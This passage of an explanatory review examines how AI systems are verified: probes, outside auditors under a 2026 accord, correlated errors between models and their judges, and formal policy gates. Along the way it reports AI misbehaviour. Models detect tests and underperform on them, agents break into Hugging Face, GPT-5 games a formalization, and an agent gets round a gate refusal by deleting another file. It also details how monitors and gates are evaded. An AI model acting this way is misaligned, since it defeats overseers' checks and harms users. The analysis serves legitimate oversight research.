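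The attempts to correct the model are better evidence for Konrad and colleagues' point. The most successful method shifted the activations along a direction associated with correct detections. It fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of 65 correct answers. The original program did the counting, so some of the 79 were probably not real misses. Changing 20 internal features linked to hazards did not affect any answer. On a second model, built so that people could adjust its medical concepts, the adjustments fixed 17 errors and spoiled 25 correct answers, no better than random changes.

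### The 9% finding

The claim that medicine is weak on monitoring rests mainly on a 2024 review that Konrad and colleagues cite. The review covered 692 documents on AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found a prospective study for post-release surveillance in 62 (9.0%) of them.

According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review article, these documents summarize the evidence that supported approval, for devices from 1995 to 2023. A manufacturer may be running a study that the summary leaves out, or may have started one later. Omissions are common. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers the same period, found that most devices had no study design or timing in the summary or in a journal article. The 9% is therefore a share of documents, but elsewhere in their paper Konrad and colleagues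 treat it as the share of devices with a surveillance plan, which nobody has measured here.

Other evidence also supports their conclusion about monitoring, however. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found that entire columns were missing and that entries were often vague, inaccurate or misleading.

### Failures that only show inside the model

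Licensing works for surgeons partly because centuries of experience with people support the assumption that someone who operates well under supervision will do much the same alone. There is no such experience with AI models, and there is some evidence against the assumption. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. They also cite work showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

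A model that behaved well whenever it detected a test could pass both its examination and its trial. Outcome monitoring might then reveal the problem only after harm has occurred, and until then the only sign might be in the model's activations. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) describes models trained to differ in an internal state that standard audits do not inspect. For agents, *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that probes on internal states identified risky behaviour more reliably than guard models' outputs did.

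Konrad and colleagues accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives. They include it among their sources of evidence and call it necessary where no other signal is reliable. But they oppose requiring it in every case, because the 53-point gap shows that understanding a model does not give control over it.

That reply answers a different objection. An authority deciding whether to approve a model only has to detect the problem and refuse approval, not correct the model. In the clinical study, detection worked but correction didn't, and Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. Konrad and colleagues' scoring also doesn't reflect their concession, since a deployment can get six out of six without anyone looking inside the model. For systems where a hidden objective is the main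 danger, an authority would have to demand internal evidence as part of independent checkability. A better reason not to require that evidence for every system is that current probes can miss kinds of deception absent from their training examples.

### The auditors promised by the end of December 2026

In the United States, the largest AI companies have begun to accept outside review, but only voluntarily. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that tests them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called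 the standards "morally binding".

The accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
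| End of December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum company standards for the controls into force |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the controls are meant partly to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Of the six properties, the commitments contribute to checkability, monitoring and accountability. None of the five ties approval to a particular use, offers affected people an appeal, or sets a trigger for withdrawing a model.

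Each company hires its own auditor, and the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm could audit controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap. Business Standard also reports that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

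OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, signed in November, give an early idea of what such audits may look like. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. The terms differ widely:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI chooses which staff the team may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security or intellectual property.
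- METR sets its own priorities, but its first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies the models' internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the terms of OpenAI's agreements with four assessors fall well short of that. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the blogger thezvi reaches the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, while welcoming the agreements and considering all four assessors good choices. thezvi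 adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The assessors are separate organisations, but much of their information comes through the company they are assessing. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly remedies this by letting Apollo tell readers where evidence is missing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee that it cannot establish independently and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo cannot publish the information but can report the refusal.

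Even auditors with full access may not have time to read all the evidence themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, finds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so auditors will probably rely more on AI agents. Agents that run on models similar to the one being audited may overlook the same things it does.

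## Whether the verifier and the system make the same mistakes

An auditor adds little if its AI agents overlook whatever the audited model overlooks. In a common failure, the system makes an error and the verifier misses it for the same underlying reason. The more often this happens, the less useful a second opinion is.

### The joint-failure formula

Let p be the probability that the system gets a case wrong, and q the probability that the verifier would accept a wrong answer to a case. The probability that a wrong answer gets through is

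P(both fail) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where r is the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 if they are unrelated and positive if they tend to occur on the same cases.

With p = q = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. Accepted errors then make up 1% of all cases if r is 0, and 5.5% (0.01 + 0.045) if r is 0.5. At r = 0.5, the verifier misses 55% of the system's errors, but a developer who tested it on mistakes planted at random across all cases would measure a miss rate of only 10%.

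Correlation matters even more when both components are reliable. If p = q = 0.001, both fail together once in a million cases when their failures are independent, but about once in 2,000 when r = 0.5.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Advocates of this method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, and engineers had already used two such programs to control the flaps of the Airbus A310. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

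Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random test cases. They then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

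Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those 1,255 cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities. Keeping the students apart did not prevent shared faults, because the same parts of the problem were hard for all of them.

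The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a prominent advocate of the method, and several former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that their own, stricter experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA experiments had never tested for independence. They added that, where UCLA had published failure rates, its programs were much less reliable than the student programs in their own experiment. Their best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. It studied 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

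Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small program, and they did not say that voting was useless. On average, a single version of the program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while a group of three versions deciding by majority failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed about once.

### The same experiment with coding agents

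*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The original specification was given to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million further cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

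Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents.

Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average for a single program is about 173. Voting mostly protected against that one program and did much less about the shared mistake. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases.

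Some kinds of variety among programs make them less likely to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language had a smaller effect, and changing the prompt had almost none. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

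### Shared errors in judgement

Language models used as verifiers usually judge answers instead of writing programs, and their errors overlap there too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the overlap among accurate models, because they would agree on a right answer that is marked wrong.

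Agreement was even closer in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Researchers can express this overlap as a number of independent votes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

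n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. More judges would hardly help, because at that correlation the formula never exceeds 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right in 99.99% of such cases.

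These sentence pairs were often ambiguous, and an "error" was any answer that differed from the majority of 100 people. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, and other tasks gave similar figures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions, 21 judges provided about as much as 2.6 independent ones. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The correlation was much higher in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

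A verifier from a different model family than the system it checks is therefore better than one from the same family, as *When Does Verification Pay Off?* also found. But its errors are still far from independent of the system's errors.

### Judges that favour familiar answers

A judge may also prefer answers like its own. This is hard to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, accounted for this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight models showed this bias, and revealing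 the names reduced it slightly.

The preference extends to models that merely resemble the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

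Other studies found no such bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards their own families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) controlled for differences in quality and found no family preference in any of three models. The task may explain part of the disagreement, since ranking eight good answers depends more on taste than deciding whether a reply is dangerous. Ranking answers with bias also differs from accepting an error. The most direct evidence on accepting errors still comes from *Verification Mirage*, where every answer was wrong and models accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models.

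### The zero-trust project

If checkers that share a model also share errors, one response is to rely on the model as little as possible. Philipp tried this in November 2026 with a project in which no AI agent or solver was trusted by default. The agents, nearly all running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

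The main target was Verus, a tool that proves properties of programs written in Rust. Verus turns a program into logical queries and accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. A bug in z3 could therefore make Verus accept a faulty program. Philipp's agents modified z3 to supply a certificate with each result, and they wrote two checkers for most kinds of certificate. The first is in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every proof. Other agents then wrote the second, a faster checker in Rust, and proved it sound with Verus.

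The system certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a separate checker for calculations on bits accepted the other 16. Three of the packages were the new checkers, so their own proofs no longer depended on trusting z3. Philipp or the agents had written the other 17 as examples, so this result does not show how well the system would do on other people's code. The agents also built two checkers for clingo, a solver for a different kind of logic program, and both accepted 15,662 of its proofs.

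The project also found faults in eight existing tools. Three proof checkers accepted false proofs, and four solvers, including z3, wrongly reported that problems with solutions were unsatisfiable. The proof checker drat-trim, for instance, reads a number with a leading zero as octal (base eight), so 010 becomes 8. If a file contains the clauses "x8" and "not x10", with the 10 written as 010, drat-trim reads the second clause as "not x8" and reports a contradiction.

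The eighth tool, a solver called Sundance, produced a valid proof about the wrong problem. Its input included the condition x = 1, withdrew it, and then added x = 2. Sundance kept both conditions and proved that they contradict each other. The project's own verified checker accepted the proof because x cannot be both 1 and 2. To catch this kind of error, a checker has to read the original problem itself, as the project's checkers for z3 do. None of the eight faults affected the certified queries.

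The agents' own tests did not reliably show whether their work was correct. One component checks that Verus's queries match an earlier stage of its translation. Separate agents reviewed its specification six times and failed it four times, although the component had reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, an agent found an input that two trusted programs read differently, and the system certified a false result. In another component, a reviewer planted 18 errors and the original tests missed 15. Three of the missed errors could have led to false proofs.

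The reviewers mostly ran on the same model as the agents whose work they rejected. These rejections are some evidence that a fresh context and instructions to look for counterexamples can make errors less correlated, but they don't show how many errors both the reviewers and the agents missed.

Philipp also planted defects deliberately, to find out which safeguards would stop them:

| Class of defect | Planted | Passed at first | Passed after fixes |
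|---|---|---|---|
| False proof about a solvable formula | 5 | 0 | – |
| Fault in the translation into queries | 39 | 0 | – |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden bypass of a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Tampering with the reported verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The formally verified parts stopped all 44 defects aimed at them, but the ordinary software that supervised the agents let through 14 of 17. In another class, two programs that read the same input agreed on all 20,000 test cases. Philipp also described backdoors that the specification would permit, but did not build any.

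The zeros in the last column show that the fixes stop these particular defects. An AI agent wrote most of the list, so the list may leave out attacks that this model would not generate. Philipp had first asked autonomous agents to invent attacks, but their safety training made them refuse or stop.

The two checkers are not fully independent. They share a specification, so an error in it would affect both. The agents working on the Rust version also read the Isabelle version, and one Rust parser follows its Isabelle counterpart. Philipp acknowledges that using a second model family would reduce the risk of shared errors in specifications, parsers and reviews.

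The proofs are better protected because different tools check them. Philipp knows of three bugs that can make the project's version of Verus accept a false theorem. Every certificate also passed a checker that does not use Verus, so these bugs do not undermine the certified results.

### How independent each kind of verifier is

A verifier can be separate from the system by being a different component, using different information, or making different errors. The kinds of verifier vary most in how much their errors differ from the system's.

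| Kind of verifier | Separate component | Separate information | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes, if it reads the original problem itself | Yes, apart from errors in the formal statement |
| Policy gate | Yes | Yes, where facts come from trusted records | Yes for the comparison, but perhaps not for translated rules |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | Yes, given a commitment that the provider cannot change | Yes, but it doesn't check whether the answer is right |
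| Probe | Partly, because it needs the model's activations | Separate from the model's words, but not from its internal state | Not when the model itself is mistaken |
| Language-model judge | Yes, if it is a different model | Depends on what the developer shows it | Often not |
| Institutional review | Yes | Often not, because the company supplies much of it | Mostly, unless the reviewers rely on similar AI models |

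A proof checker's verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof. In the formula, a sound checker has a q of zero, so both terms are zero and the correlation does not matter. This holds only if the checker is sound, and drat-trim was not. The checker's guarantee also covers only the formal statement, and if one model wrote both the statement and the proof, a single misunderstanding can affect both.

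A policy gate has this problem whenever a model translates the rules. Suppose a shop allows refunds "within 30 days" of purchase, but its policy doesn't say when the 30 days start. If the agent and the model that translates the policy into formal rules both count from delivery, the gate will approve the late refunds that the agent wrongly requests, even if it compares dates correctly. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare several models' translations, but if those models tend to misread the same phrases, their agreement is weaker evidence than if their errors were independent. Having a person write the rule and taking the facts from a payment record would avoid this shared source of error.

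A probe relies on representations that the model formed in training, so it makes the same mistake whenever the model represents a false claim as true, even if it catches most cases where the model outputs a claim it represents as false.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

To measure how often the system and the verifier fail together, researchers need cases with known answers and, for each case, a record of whether the system erred and whether the verifier accepted the result. The errors must be ones the system itself made. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones its system tends to make.

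To test for shared mistakes, a developer could collect 300 of the system's errors and 300 errors of similar difficulty from unrelated systems. If the verifier accepts 165 of the system's errors and 30 of the others, its miss rates are 55% and 10%, and the 45-point difference directly measures shared failure. The correct answers used to identify errors must come from a source independent of the models, such as a physical measurement or an exact calculation. If a third language model supplied them, an error common to all three models would count as a correct answer.

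Nogueira and colleagues use a baseline that assumes two programs fail independently. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. For example, programs that fail six and five of 30 tests should share one failure on average, so five shared failures would suggest a common weakness.

Reporting only the correlation between the system's errors and the verifier's failures can be misleading. Suppose the system errs on 10% of cases and the verifier fails on 1%, all of them cases where the system erred. This is the worst possible overlap, but the correlation is only about 0.3, the maximum for these two rates. The share of the system's errors that the verifier accepts is easier to interpret. Here it is 10%, ten times the verifier's overall failure rate.

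Each kind of verifier needs its own version of the test. For a policy gate, researchers could have people and models translate the same policy separately, then count how often the agent breaks the rules where the model's translation is wrong. For a probe, they should count deliberate lies and sincere mistakes separately, because a probe that detects lies may not detect mistakes. For a language-model judge, they should repeat the measurement after training the system to satisfy the judge, because that training may steer the system towards errors the judge misses.

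A second model would be a cheap and valuable check if a judge from another family turned out to be hardly more likely to accept the system's errors than those of other systems. The error correlations found so far are often between 0.3 and 0.5. At that level, a second model is still useful, but multiplying the two error rates would underestimate the risk that both models are wrong.

Such tests cannot cover very rare failures. If a verifier catches all 300 errors in a sample, the developer can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 1% of errors. A system that errs once in 10,000 cases would need about three million cases to produce 300 errors. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires, and that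 the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

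## Whether the formal rule says what people meant

A sound verifier can enforce the wrong rule perfectly. Suppose a shop's written policy allows refunds up to the amount the customer paid, within 30 days of delivery. Four things can go wrong between this sentence and the message the customer finally reads:

- The rule is missing. The engineer encodes the limit on the amount and forgets the 30 days.
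- The translation is wrong. The formal rule counts the 30 days from purchase.
- The facts go into the wrong variables. The rule is right, but the software fills "amount paid" with the listed price.
- The report of the verdict is wrong. The gate denies the refund, and the chatbot tells the customer that the money is on its way.

### How NOMOS compiles a policy

*NOMOS* has unusually detailed measurements of the errors that arise when a language model writes the rules. It turns a written policy into a gate in four passes:

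1. Parse: a program splits the policy into clauses.
2. Extract: a language model proposes rules for each clause. It has to choose conditions from a list that a person prepared, such as "the user has not been authenticated", and name the tools that each condition blocks. It does this five times, so that a later vote can discard unstable rules.
3. Resolve: a program compares each proposed rule with the list of tools and their inputs, and repairs or rejects rules that cannot work.
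4. Materialize: a program writes out the surviving rules, each with the clause it came from.

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation by looking up the user's ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two lookups that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past its first step. The resolve pass, which has a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition, removed the two lookups from the blocked list and kept the rest of the rule.

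| Defect found by the resolve pass | Airline (79 proposed rules) | Retail (53 proposed rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the user's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an input that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
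| Total repaired or rejected | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

Most of the other proposals were duplicates, and 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules went into use. In a separate extraction with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A leading commercial model made two of the same kinds of error, so the checks are still needed even with a stronger translator.

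These checks only compare names, so a rule can pass them all and still mean the opposite of its clause. *NOMOS* adds a replay test, which applies the new rules to recorded conversations of an agent that had no gate. If a rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool in conversations where the agent completed its task, the rule is probably wrong for that tool. One telecom clause told the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned it into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, and the replay refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition was also applied to the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls, so that part of the rule could stay.

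To measure violations, the developers used separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop:

| Result | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-changing calls that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| The same, if one "yes" from the user covers several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed in one attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
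| Tasks completed in three attempts out of three | 23.0% | 37.0% | 30.7% | 27.9% |

The only statistically clear change in task success shown here is the rise from 23.0% to 37.0%. The airline agent made far fewer changes with the gate (116, compared with 353 without it) but completed more tasks, so the gate did not lower the violation rate simply by stopping useful work.

### Defects that the checks missed

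The airline's policy says that customers cannot modify basic economy flights, but it lets them pay for a better cabin on the same flights. The rule that a model compiled from this policy blocks both, because one tool makes both changes. The rule passed the static checks and the replay test. All 15 refusals sampled under it blocked a change of cabin only, and at least four were clearly wrong. The reference rules, which a person wrote by hand, also apply the ban too broadly, so the evaluation counted some permitted upgrades as violations.

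Another compiled rule was too weak. A policy for a travel assistant allows a calendar event only if the user asked for its title and participants, but the rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. When a user asked for an email and the agent read a planted instruction to create a calendar event, the gate let the agent create it. Two rules can also deadlock if each blocks the tool the other requires. The resolve pass, which examines rules one at a time, accepted such a pair.

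Missing rules are the hardest errors to notice because they don't cause any check to fail. More than half of the remaining retail violations (21 of 40) involved two clauses that the compiler had not encoded, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. The first version of the reference rules had also omitted these cases. When the developers added them to the reference rules, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the gate had not changed.

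Facts also reached the wrong variables. In an early rule set for a workplace chat assistant, a rule against unknown recipients read an input called "recipient", which several of the tools it guarded did not have. The rule never fired for those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through them. Simply comparing names catches this error, but would not catch one from another test. A user asked an agent to delete file 11, and the gate refused. The agent then deleted file 1 instead, which the gate allowed because the user's message contained a "1" as the number of a list item.

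### The right verdict with the wrong meaning

Singh and colleagues study how to detect translations that change a rule's meaning but not the solver's answer. For a customer who paid 80 dollars, the correct rule is "refund ≤ 80", but a careless translator might write "refund ≥ 80". If the question is whether any refund is possible, the solver returns "satisfiable" for both.

A better test uses the solver to search for a value that satisfies one formula and violates the other. Here it could return 50, which proves that the two differ. But this test requires a correct formula for comparison, and a company that had one would not need the translation. Singh and colleagues used such comparisons to label training examples, then trained a language model to judge a translation from the original text alone. Of 950 translations in their main test, 260 had the right verdict but the wrong meaning. The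 trained model separated these from correct translations with an AUROC of 0.961. The solver's verdict alone necessarily scores 0.5, because it is right in both groups. The classifier performs well, but relying on it means that trusting the logical proof also requires trusting a statistical judgement.

Another method translates the formula back into English, formalizes that text again, and has a solver compare the two formulas. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried it on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A separate language model measured 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change of meaning in rules that failed the comparison as in rules that passed. A failure is therefore a useful warning, but a pass is only weak evidence that the formula kept the rule's meaning. If the model reads "within 30 days" as 30 days from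 purchase, the English version will say "within 30 days of purchase", and the second formula will match the first. When Singh and colleagues tested round-trip translation on errors that preserve the verdict, its AUROC was only 0.578.

Work on mathematics gives some idea of how common such errors are. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent translated 227 mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also met the study's standard for preserving meaning. One translation dropped the condition that the matrices in a group have inverses. When a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library defines its inverse as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix met every condition of the formal statement but not its conclusion.

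Newer models translate problems more accurately. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tests translations of problems that have a single right answer. If provers can prove two different answers correct, that suggests the formal statement is wrong. The test flagged 1.8% of 626 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. The true error rate could be considerably higher, because a wrong translation that still permits only one answer passes the test.

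A translator may also correct a mistake that it should have preserved, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls silent correction. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean. Human experts compared the translations with the originals and found that 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps were translated unfaithfully. Often the model had fixed a student's small algebra mistake. If a model translated a company's policy this way, it could hide a drafting error from the people who need to correct it.

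### Do models game the translation?

A model can make a proof succeed by changing the statement, which is easier than proving the original. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) count an error as gaming only if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They found no systematic gaming when one model wrote the translation and the proof together, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure instead.

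The results were worse when the model had to finalize its translation first and prove the conclusion in a second step. GPT-5 added assumptions in the second step in 107 of 909 runs, most often the conclusion itself. A program can catch this by comparing the two steps. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed anything in the second step, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first, which this comparison can't detect. In one problem, it wrote in its reasoning that a certain interpretation of a premise would make the theorem trivial, and then used that interpretation.

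This is mildly reassuring about intent but less so about detection, because another language model did most of the judging and missed at least one error that the model being judged had openly described in its reasoning. Both models date from 2025, and neither had been trained with a reward for finished proofs in this setting.

### Cedar policies and MANTRA's tests

A high block rate can look like good coverage when a policy is merely too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, the rule language that Amazon's gate also uses. Cedar's tools rejected drafts with bad syntax, contradictions or rules with no effect, and a second language model checked whether the draft matched the text. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of the 88 rules by hand.

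The Cedar policy blocked 167 of 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent had broken none of the 23 hand-coded rules. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to wider coverage, which is plausible. But across all their test conditions, the policy blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and a faulty policy that forbade every change would have blocked all of them. The study did not measure how many of the blocked changes were legitimate, or whether an agent could still do its job under the policy, so it provides little evidence on whether the rules match what people meant by them.

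Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, compare two translations of the same procedural manual. A language model writes a list of checks for a particular task, for example that the agent must not order a new monitor if one is in stock. It separately writes a world model, which describes when each tool may be used and what it changes. An SMT solver then looks for a sequence of tool calls that passes the checks but breaks the world model, or the reverse. Each sequence it finds exposes an error in one of the two translations, and the system repairs the error or passes it to a person.

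The method produced 703 draft tests in six domains, of which 285 survived. Anand and colleagues inspected every test that had passed automatically and found none in which the two translations shared a mistake. This is better evidence than agreement between the translations alone, but GPT-5.4 wrote both translations, and the inspectors knew that the tests had already passed the solver's check. The solver also checked only sequences of up to 16 calls, so it would miss any conflict that needs a longer one.

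### From the solver's verdict to the answer

Even a correct verdict about a correct formula can be misreported. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the process into formalizing the question, deciding it and narrating the result. The solver's certificate covers only the decision. The narration is easy to get backwards because the verdict that confirms a property is "unsatisfiable", which sounds like a failure.

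Five open models received verdicts that had already been checked and were asked for a plain answer. With neutral prompts, four models always reported the verdict correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. When misleading text appeared in the material beside the verdict, all five models sometimes stated the opposite conclusion. Warning them in advance reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

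When the answer is a plain yes or no, ordinary software can generate the sentence from the verdict, so that "denied" always produces "Your refund was not approved", whatever the model writes. Any explanation the model adds is still unverified. If it says the customer missed the deadline when the real reason was the amount, the customer may give up a valid claim even though the verdict is right.

### A payment limit and a ban on deception

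A verifier can check a payment limit by comparing two numbers that the shop already records, but it has no such records for a rule such as "do not deceive the user". It would need to establish both what the system takes to be true and what the user will come to believe. A true sentence can deceive, as when an agent says that a flight "has had no delays this week" and omits that the airline cancelled it twice. An agent can also deceive by saying nothing, so checking each sentence separately isn't enough.

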